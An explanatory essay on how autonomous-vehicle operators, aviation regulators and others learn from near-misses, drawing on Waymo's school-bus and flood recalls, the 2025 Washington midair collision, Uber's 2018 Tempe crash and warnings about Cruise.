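# How operators of autonomous vehicles learn from near-misses and surprises before crashes happen

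## Near-misses, surprises and the limits of crash counts

Learning from near-misses means studying events that did no harm in order to prevent accidents. Aviation has done this for decades. Companies that run driverless cars adopted the practice more recently, and they have plenty of data because the cars' sensors record how each vehicle moved and much of what happened around it.

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a car belonging to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came out of a side street towards a school bus. The bus had stopped to let students off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and drove away down the other side. The car had no driver, and nobody was hurt. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle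 safety, described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The next morning, the company could put the event down to an awkward angle of approach and carry on, or keep every car away from school buses until it knows more. To choose sensibly, it needs to know how often the same thing happens and why. Crash statistics show neither, because there was no crash. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with a single media report in its file and no recorded crashes, injuries or deaths. Its investigators reasoned that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely because Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week.

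### The terms

The Atlanta car was running an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human driver. The conditions the developer intends the system to drive in, such as roads, speeds and weather, are its operational design domain (ODD). In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and kept going at reduced speed. Waymo narrowed the ODD that same day to exclude times and places where a fast road was likely to flood, as it told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

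A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck, another person's action or a late recovery. A surprise is a field event that developers did not foresee in their safety reasoning, whether or not it came close to causing harm. School buses show why the two should be kept separate.

Government Technology quoted a complaint about a Waymo that drove past a stopped school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. This was a near-miss, but the hazard is a familiar one that developers didn't need the event to learn about. School buses have stop arms because children cross there.

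The other example is the earliest case that Waymo later traced to one particular fault. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and went on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The car hit nothing and drew no citation. Waymo explained the fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, and that feature had caused no such trouble until a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drive it on to clear the path. With an empty bus on a deserted street, the event would have been harmless but still a surprise, because two reasonable pieces of software had combined to produce behaviour the developers had not intended.

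Developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be that the car stays stopped for as long as a school bus shows its signals, supported by simulator runs and road logs. A car that drives off early contradicts the claim even on an empty street. Some engineers therefore tie each claim to a measurement with a threshold, called a safety performance indicator.

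A lagging indicator, such as the rate of injury crashes, measures harm that has already occurred. In Phoenix, through December 2025, Waymo's cars were in 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.98 for the company's benchmark human driver, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A leading indicator is measured before harm occurs and is meant to predict it, such as how often a car moves off too soon per thousand school-bus encounters. A count of harmless events is a useful guide only if it rises and falls with at least some crashes, which has to be shown with evidence.

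In US law, a recall means that a manufacturer formally gives notice of a safety defect and fixes it for free. For an ADS the fix is usually a software update, and the decision to recall can come before or after it. In the school-bus case, Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December 2025, about two weeks after the last affected car had received the new software. In the flood case, it decided within four days, while its engineers were still working on a final remedy.

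### Why deaths are too rare to steer by

Suppose a fleet causes an average of λ deaths per mile. Over N miles, the expected number of deaths is λN, and if deaths occur independently, the probability of none is e^(−λN). The 95% upper confidence bound on λ is the rate above which this probability would be less than 5%. Setting e^(−λN) equal to 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, or about 3. So after N miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is about 3/N.

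*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives 39,345 US road deaths over 3.3 trillion vehicle miles in 2024, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles. (NHTSA has since revised the count to 39,254, in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), which barely changes the rate.) Dividing 3 by that rate gives 250 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average American driver. The distance grows as human driving gets safer. At the 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles that NHTSA estimated for the first half of 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), it is about 294 million miles.

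In 2016 Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation using the 2013 rate and got 275 million miles, which they reported in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND. They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fleets now accumulate miles much faster. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since the end of March, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. At that pace, driving 250 million miles takes about fifteen months.

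The method is still inadequate, for two reasons. First, the zero-death case is a simplification. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to Tucson.com. Counting one death, regardless of blame, raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to roughly 395 million miles. Second, the zero-death test is very hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would still fail more than three times in four.

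Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than putting a ceiling on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. An operator that waited for this evidence would have it only after those people had died.

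Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any software update, change of equipment or expansion into new areas can weaken the predictive value of past data. The school-bus fault allows a rough estimate of the effect. The faulty release was in wide use from mid-September 2025 until Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. At its pace at the time, the fleet would have driven perhaps 16 million miles in those seven or eight weeks. If only those miles counted, a record with no deaths would have shown only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, which is about sixteen times the rate for human drivers. This calculation discards too much, because an update leaves most of a car's behaviour unchanged and much of the older evidence still applies, though nobody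 can say in advance which parts no longer do.

Injuries are a better guide than deaths because they are more frequent. By the same formula, about four million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher than Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 77 per 100 million miles. Waymo publishes crash rates with 95% confidence intervals for cities where it has driven far enough to compare, and it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark across five of them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, found 81% fewer per mile in a study of 50 million earlier Waymo miles. Scanlon and colleagues call performance on the road the gold standard for judging safety, which seems right for the question of whether the cars are safer overall.

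Crash rates are a poor way to find the next fault. The school-bus behaviour caused no collisions, so a manager who watched only those rates that autumn would have missed it. Totals can hide a cluster even when people do get hurt. Koopman imagines a country in which driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman uses this deliberately extreme example mainly to argue about what the public will accept, but it equally shows how an improving average can hide a serious danger to one group.

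Outsiders see even less because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Nobody can therefore compute a crash rate from the reports alone, Scanlon and colleagues note. IIHS president David Harkey has said that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

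### From event to fix

To learn earlier, an operator has to study the near-misses and surprises themselves. It repeats six steps in a loop: detect, judge, restrict, find the cause, fix, and check that the fix worked.

Operators detect events first through field monitoring, the continuous search of data from vehicles in service for unsafe or unexpected behaviour. Waymo found its 5 mph case this way. People outside the company also notice events. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the news, and many school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Someone then has to judge how bad the event could have been and how often it happens. At Waymo, an internal Field Safety Committee considered the comparative risk of the school-bus behaviour, and a Safety Board later looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally.

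An operating restriction limits where or when the cars may drive while the company studies or repairs a problem. It reduces service, but the company can impose it before anyone understands the fault, which is why Waymo could restrict driving near flood-prone roads on the day of the event. Finding the cause took longer with the school buses. Engineers noticed in October that cars were passing stopped buses more often, and traced the increase to the conflict between the two pieces of software. The fix reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November.

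Checking whether a fix worked is the easiest step to skip, because by then everyone believes the problem is over. By late January 2026 Waymo had received at least four more school-bus violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. Under the 3/N formula, a company that wants to show its cars now fail fewer than one in a thousand school-bus encounters needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so the check could take weeks, while one based on deaths would take years.

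### Who does what

The operator has most of the data and can act fastest. Waymo owns every car it runs, so it can update the whole fleet's software without asking anyone's permission or waiting for individual owners to schedule appointments.

NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Its Office of Defects Investigation can open a case without a crash, as it did after the school-bus incident in Atlanta, and then demand information. The office wrote to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents.

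The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. It also investigates events in which nobody crashed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one that involved wrong advice from remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises a driverless vehicle that still does the driving. The board is thorough but slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a preliminary report within 30 days and the final one after 12 to 24 months, by which time the software under investigation will have changed many times.

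States write traffic law, including the duty to stop for a school bus, and some also decide whether a driverless service may operate. California, for example, requires permits, which its regulators can suspend.

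## Aviation: reporting close calls, and the warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

For most of its history, aviation learned from crashes. Public grief over the football coach Knute Rockne's death in a 1931 crash forced the US Department of Commerce to start publishing accident reports. In 1956, 128 people died when two aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon. Congress responded by creating what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. Aleksandar Bauranov recounts this history in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

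The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was also founded after a crash, but one that a near-miss had preceded. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach without crashing. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's pilots. SMS Pro's *Near-Misses Lessons for Aviation Safety Managers*, a guide from a company that sells safety software, links the crash to the founding of ASRS in 1976.

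### What happens to a report

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on the Washington accident, describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all file reports voluntarily. The FAA set up the system jointly with NASA, which runs it to keep reporters' names confidential. A pilot who has just broken a rule has good reason not to write to the FAA, which, unlike NASA, can suspend a pilot's licence.

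Specialists first read the reports for hazards and immediately alert the organisations concerned if they find something critical. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the reporter, code each record by type and add it to a public database that goes back to 1988. The staff also send bulletins and newsletters, and hold a monthly safety call with the industry.

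In April 2024 a pilot filed a report about a landing at Reagan National, the airport beside the Potomac in Washington. The aircraft's collision-warning system had sounded on the approach, and its display showed a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter and had heard nothing about it from the controller. The landing was otherwise normal. The pilot suggested timing approaches so that airliners and helicopters did not cross at the same point on the river.

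A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, protects reporters by barring the FAA from using their ASRS reports in enforcement actions. The rule does not cover accidents or criminal offences, and the FAA can still pursue a mistake it learns about in another way.

Many airlines run a parallel scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, with stricter conditions. A committee of company, union and safety-oversight representatives decides whether to accept each report. The report must be prompt and detailed, and any rule-breaking must have been inadvertent and without gross negligence. The committee rejects cases that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification. Nobody can use an accepted report to discipline the person who filed it. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

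This arrangement is called non-punitive reporting. The organisation agrees not to punish honest mistakes, and in return it learns about events that only the people involved could have described.

### Flight recorders and pooled data

Pilots can report only what they notice, so airlines also analyse flight recorder data from aircraft that landed safely. This practice is called flight operations quality assurance.

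Collision warnings are one of the things they look for. An airliner's warning system issues a traffic advisory when another aircraft is near, and a resolution advisory when the crew must climb or descend to avoid it. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the Washington collision, counted its resolution advisories and included the count in a safety index. It expressed its safety data as rates per 10,000 flights so that busy and quiet months were comparable.

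Since 2007 airlines have also pooled such data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA oversees. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details, combines the airlines' data with radar tracks and safety reports, and gives members dashboards for comparing themselves with others. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. By the time of the NTSB's investigation, the programme had access to digital records from more than 32 million flights.

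Airlines share their data on condition that it stays confidential, so even the NTSB may request only information related to specific airline accidents, and the programme's board must approve each request. The pooled data is also slow to become available. PSA told investigators that its submissions took three to six months to appear on the dashboards.

The US military has been trying to improve its own near-miss reporting. The Defense Department commissioned a study from CNA, a research organisation, which published *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting* (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025). Nana and colleagues argue that near-misses are worth studying because they may share precursors with real accidents.

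### Whether reporting reduces accidents

There is little direct evidence that reporting close calls has made flying safer. Bauranov credits aviation's safety record to a century of learning across the industry, and notes that US airlines had no passenger deaths in ten of the last fifteen years. By the essay's figures, fatal accidents fell from 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. Most or all of that hundredfold fall came before the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) existed. Jet engines, radar, better training and stricter certification arrived over the same decades, so their effects can't be cleanly separated from the effect of learning.

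Bauranov adds that flying is now another thousand times safer than in the 1970s, but this does not fit the essay's other numbers. By those numbers, airliners fly about 7 billion miles a year, so the claimed rate would mean one fatal accident roughly every 137 years. The improvement since the 1970s is real but must be much smaller, and it too has several possible causes, including the collision-warning systems.

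Comparing airlines that joined a reporting scheme with those that did not would give only weak evidence of the scheme's effect on safety, because the more careful airlines may have joined first. The number of reports is no better as a measure, because it rises both when flying gets more dangerous and when staff come to trust the system.

The NTSB records that one civilian helicopter operator in Washington changed its procedures after learning from the investigation that its aircraft had been setting off resolution advisories in airliners. This shows how a report could prevent an accident, but one case can't show how often that happens.

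### The collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines flight operated by PSA was approaching Reagan National from the south. The controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway, and they agreed. An approach to runway 33 crosses the east bank of the Potomac at low altitude. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the same bank on Helicopter Route 4, a published path with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

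The controller pointed out the airliner to the helicopter crew when it was more than six nautical miles away and was one of several sets of lights in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye (visual separation). The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified it. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board.

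The helicopter was too high, but the route left almost no room below landing airliners even for a crew that flew it correctly. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path to runway 33, and closer if the helicopter strayed out over the river.

Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below the published altitude would keep them clear of airliners, but FAA officials testified that they had never designed the routes to separate the two. In practice, controllers kept them apart, usually by telling helicopters to wait until the airliner had landed. Controllers did this by judgement, as no written procedure required it. One Army pilot estimated having flown Route 4 about two hundred times and having met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. Each time, the tower had told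 the pilot to hold. The pilot said the possibility of a conflict had never come to mind.

### The warnings and who held them

After the accident, ASIAS analysts reviewed radar data covering 944,179 airline operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They counted 15,214 occasions, about thirteen a day, when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and the airliner was arriving in all 85.

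The 15,214 cases may include few near-misses. Radar does not show whether the pilots could see each other, and helicopters keeping clear by eye would often have come within a mile of an airliner on routine flights. The total reflects how much the airport relied on visual separation. The 85 cases are more worrying, and amount to roughly one in every 11,000 operations, or about two a month.

Other warnings sat in separate systems, each with its own users.

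| Data on helicopters and airliners near the airport | What it contained | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls | Airlines (their own reports), ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports, January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 reports of close calls | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
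| ASRS, 1988 to 2024 | 33 reports of close calls | Anyone |
| Airliners' flight recorders, 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories | Airlines (their own data), ASIAS |
| FAA radar analysis of Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet | FAA air traffic organisation |
| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | Army |

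Some of these records probably describe the same events, so the rows cannot be added up. Even so, the NTSB was confident that people had reported more than one close call a month over the four years before the accident.

Fear does little to explain the Army's empty row, since investigators found that its pilots felt free to raise safety concerns with their commanders. The pilots barely used the near-miss reporting tool the Army gave them in 2020, and they offered no reasons. The NTSB pointed to research in which pilots elsewhere said they didn't report because it takes effort, they worry about the consequences, and they doubt that anything will change. It recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out which barriers applied.

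The Army also did not monitor flight recorder data for safety. Policy required it to monitor flight data, but an Army safety official testified that the Defense Department had declined to pay for the programme. The Army analysed data from its Black Hawks only for maintenance. The FAA later examined radar tracks from the thirteen months before the accident and found that 260 of the 523 helicopters using the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. An Army analyst with the same data could have seen that crews were not keeping to the altitude they believed kept them safe.

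PSA had a working safety programme but also missed the danger. Airliners' warning systems do not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet, to avoid nuisance alarms near the ground, so they issued none over the stretch of river where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. Traffic advisories continue lower down, but about half the airliners using the airport did not save them for later analysis. The usual leading indicator, the rate of resolution advisories, could not register the danger at that crossing. By that measure the airport looked better than average, with 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally.

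### Why nobody acted

The FAA had the most complete information, because its air traffic organisation could draw on nearly all of these sources. It also controlled the helicopter routes, and its controllers had seen the problem twelve years earlier.

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area of the 2025 collision. Tower controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members told the NTSB they raised the idea again in later years. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. Investigators found no record of the requests or of any answer.

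In 2022 the group made a smaller request, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to make pilots more alert, including one where the aircraft would later collide. The FAA's charting office refused because its specifications reserve hotspots for aircraft moving on the ground. It did adopt the group's changes to helicopter zones from the same proposal, after a review of noise complaints.

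FAA rules also called for an annual review of helicopter routes. The agency could not produce documents showing that anyone had done one for Washington.

The FAA had another chance to notice the danger through a program called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment, which scores encounters between aircraft by their distance and closing speed and passes the riskiest to human reviewers. It flagged 874 encounters around Reagan National between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers did not class any of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The NTSB found that reviewers had relied on subjective judgement and looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. Aircraft can come much too close without breaking a rule, particularly when their pilots are keeping apart by eye.

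National monitoring did not help, because it combined all the traffic at each airport. Encounters between helicopters and airliners were a small part of the total, and Reagan National did not stand out. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter, so analysts had no agreed figure to track from year to year and no threshold that required a response. A safety performance indicator of the kind some engineers attach to a safety case would have supplied both. It would have tested the claim that a helicopter on Route 4 stays safely clear of aircraft landing on runway 33, and a few months of radar data would have been enough to put that claim in doubt.

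A former quality-control specialist at the tower told investigators that most losses of separation went unreported, that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad, and that she suffered retaliation for raising such issues. But controllers said they were comfortable using the voluntary reporting programme, and they did file reports through it. Both accounts can be true, because controllers can use a confidential channel even when managers fail to respond properly to what is reported.

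Before the collision, aviation officials in Washington had done more to collect near-misses than to act on them. More reports from pilots would have helped the Army, which had none. They would probably have made little difference at the FAA, where controllers had already reported where the danger was and proposed a remedy. The FAA lacked an official with a duty to respond to the controllers and the authority to close or move the route.

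### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB's statement of probable cause first cited the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to regularly review the route and available data or act on recommendations. The board also cited the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to see and stay clear of the airplane, the workload and poor risk assessment in the tower, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. It listed the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

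It made 50 recommendations. Several deal directly with the gap between data and action:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.
- It should tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been in a near-collision or triggered a resolution advisory, while the data still exists.
- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general should audit how air traffic facilities share safety data and whether they involve outside operators.

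The FAA imposed restrictions immediately after the accident and, about six weeks later, on 14 March 2025, removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. The controllers' proposal had gone twelve years without progress. Other changes after the accident were slower. In July 2026, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the serious gaps were no closer to being fixed, although Congress had taken significant steps. Legislators had left for their August recess without acting on a final bill.

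### A fleet that records itself

Driverless cars avoid the Army's main problem of relying on pilots to decide whether an event is worth the paperwork, because cameras, laser sensors and logs record every trip. Bauranov points out in Issues in Science and Technology that engineers can replay these recordings, whereas investigators of the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic spent two years looking for the wreck.

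But someone still has to find the near-misses in the recorded data. The Army didn't look for them in its Black Hawk data, which it used only for maintenance, and a robotaxi company can overlook its own if it searches only for hard braking or contact. The company's choice of what to search for determines which events it learns about, much as a pilot's decision to report does in aviation, and in both cases nobody may notice that events are missing.

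Pilots also report problems that nobody has written a search to find. In one of the ASRS reports about runway 33, a pilot attributed a close call to confusion over where aircraft were supposed to be during the approach. A flight recorder would have shown the evasive turn but not the confusion. When a driving system misreads a street, its log may look like that of an uneventful trip because the software detected nothing wrong. Someone else has to notice the error, such as a passenger, a police officer, a school-bus driver, or an employee who gives remote assistance or reviews the footage. Non-punitive reporting still matters for those employees, because they may be the first to see a fault in a product their company is eager to expand.

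Unlike the organisations involved in the Washington collision, a robotaxi operator both holds the data and controls the software. The FAA was in nearly the same position with Route 4 and still did nothing for twelve years, so having both does not ensure that an operator will act. Unlike airlines, robotaxi operators have no confidential, non-punitive system for sharing near-misses with each other, which is one reason Bauranov and others want to copy aviation's institutions. For now, a company that discovers a dangerous behaviour in its own cars is free to warn only its own people, as United did in 1974.

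## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: warnings before people were hurt

Uber and Cruise each ran self-driving cars on American streets until one of the cars gravely hurt a pedestrian. In both cases, people had raised concerns before the accident. Neither programme exists today. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

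In some of these warnings, people described the problem that later caused harm, as the Washington controllers did when they asked the FAA to move Route 4. Other warnings showed only that the company handled risk badly. Engineers can fix a specific problem once someone points it out, but managers who learn only that their company handles risk badly have reason to worry without knowing where to look.

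### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than a hundred yards from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental ADS hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

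*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the last seconds before Uber's car hit a woman in 2018. The car's sensors detected her in time to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
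| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer; braking suppressed |
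| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not work out that the object was moving steadily across the road. It also had no built-in assumption that people cross outside crosswalks, so it could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

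Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, the software waited one second before braking. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alarm during it. If the permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. If braking could only soften the impact, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber told investigators it had designed the system this way so that the car would not brake violently for hazards that weren't real.

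The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

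That left the operator as the only protection. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Until autumn 2017, a second employee rode in the passenger seat to log unusual events. Uber then simplified the logging with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

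### What Uber could have seen

Uber's records of earlier crashes alone gave little reason to study pedestrians crossing mid-block. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, they listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In two more, a passer-by vandalised a stopped car. Of the remaining two cars, one hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and the other hit a parked car when its operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle.

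Ordinary driving gave a much better warning. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, although the NTSB's analysis describes the encounters as occasional. Uber also trained operators on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road outside crosswalks. The company had therefore prepared its employees for a hazard that it had left out of its software's predictions. Anyone who compared the training course with the software design could have found this omission, which contributed directly to the crash.

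Another warning came from the cameras that filmed the operators. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The true number was probably higher, because managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. Psychologists had long known that people monitor an automated system poorly when it rarely fails, an effect called automation complacency. The Tempe operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. With hard braking suppressed, an attentive operator was the last safeguard, so the phone violations also showed how a crash could happen.

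Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations had taken on responsibility for safety without experience in safety management. The NTSB named the vehicle operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing as contributing factors.

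### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit, its software chief and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December after verifying its claims with current and former Uber employees, according to Fortune (2018).

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. By Miller's count, a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. Smart Cities Dive reported that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take control every one to three miles.

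If cars were damaged every other day, Uber would have had about 14 incidents in February alone, compared with the 37 in its records for a year and a half. The NTSB's list covered only cars that were driving themselves, while Miller may also have counted scrapes that happened while people were driving. The gap still shows how much an operator's assessment of its own safety depends on which events it counts.

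The email also described how Uber handled incident reports. Miller had written up a near-crash in November 2017 and urged colleagues to investigate, but was told that such incidents happen, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures*. In another case, a car swerved onto a sidewalk and kept driving, which Miller alleged the company "essentially ignored" for days. Uber told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that a manager had replied to the email and promised to look into the claims.

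Most of Miller's complaints were about weaknesses in the organisation. Even an alarming incident such as a car on a sidewalk would not have led engineers to the discarded tracking history or the one-second delay in braking. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that Miller also asked Uber to put a second person back in each car. This proposal addressed the causes of the crash much more directly, because a colleague in the passenger seat could have objected to the television show or shouted when the woman appeared.

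Executives had only five days to review a long list of allegations, but they could have parked the cars in the meantime, and they had already had four months to respond to the November report.

### Cruise before October 2023

Cruise began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021. The city, the public and Cruise's own staff soon complained.

The city complained mostly about cars getting in the way. Emergency crews reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the count later rose to 74 (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). These counts include robotaxis other than Cruise's. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person, but they delayed and distracted firefighters.

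The complaints were often about cars that had stopped in the street when they met a situation they could not handle. In the October accident, the Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still, so the complaints did not point to this failure. If anything, pressure to stop blocking streets would have favoured the pull-over manoeuvre that later injured the pedestrian.

A more relevant earlier crash involved a Cruise robotaxi following an articulated bus. The software tracked the front half of the bus but ignored the back half, even though the sensors had detected it, and the car hit the back half. Koopman and Widen describe this crash without naming Cruise. Losing track of a large object directly ahead is a different fault from failing to track a person under the car, but it was a good reason to ask when else the software might discard something very close.

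Members of the public had filmed Cruise cars driving too close to pedestrians. In one video, a car accelerated into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing. When NHTSA opened an investigation after the October accident, it wrote that the total number of such incidents was unknown. The agency had no easy way for people to report dangerous driving by an autonomous vehicle, according to 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*.

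In November 2023, the news site The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents that raised concerns about children's safety. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*, one safety assessment included a warning that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children", and in one test a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it. In another document, quoted by Futurism, staff wrote that after running simulations they could not rule out that a driverless car would have struck a child. The Intercept also reported that Cruise had run fewer driverless cars in the daytime so that they would encounter fewer children. Cruise publicly defended itself against the allegations.

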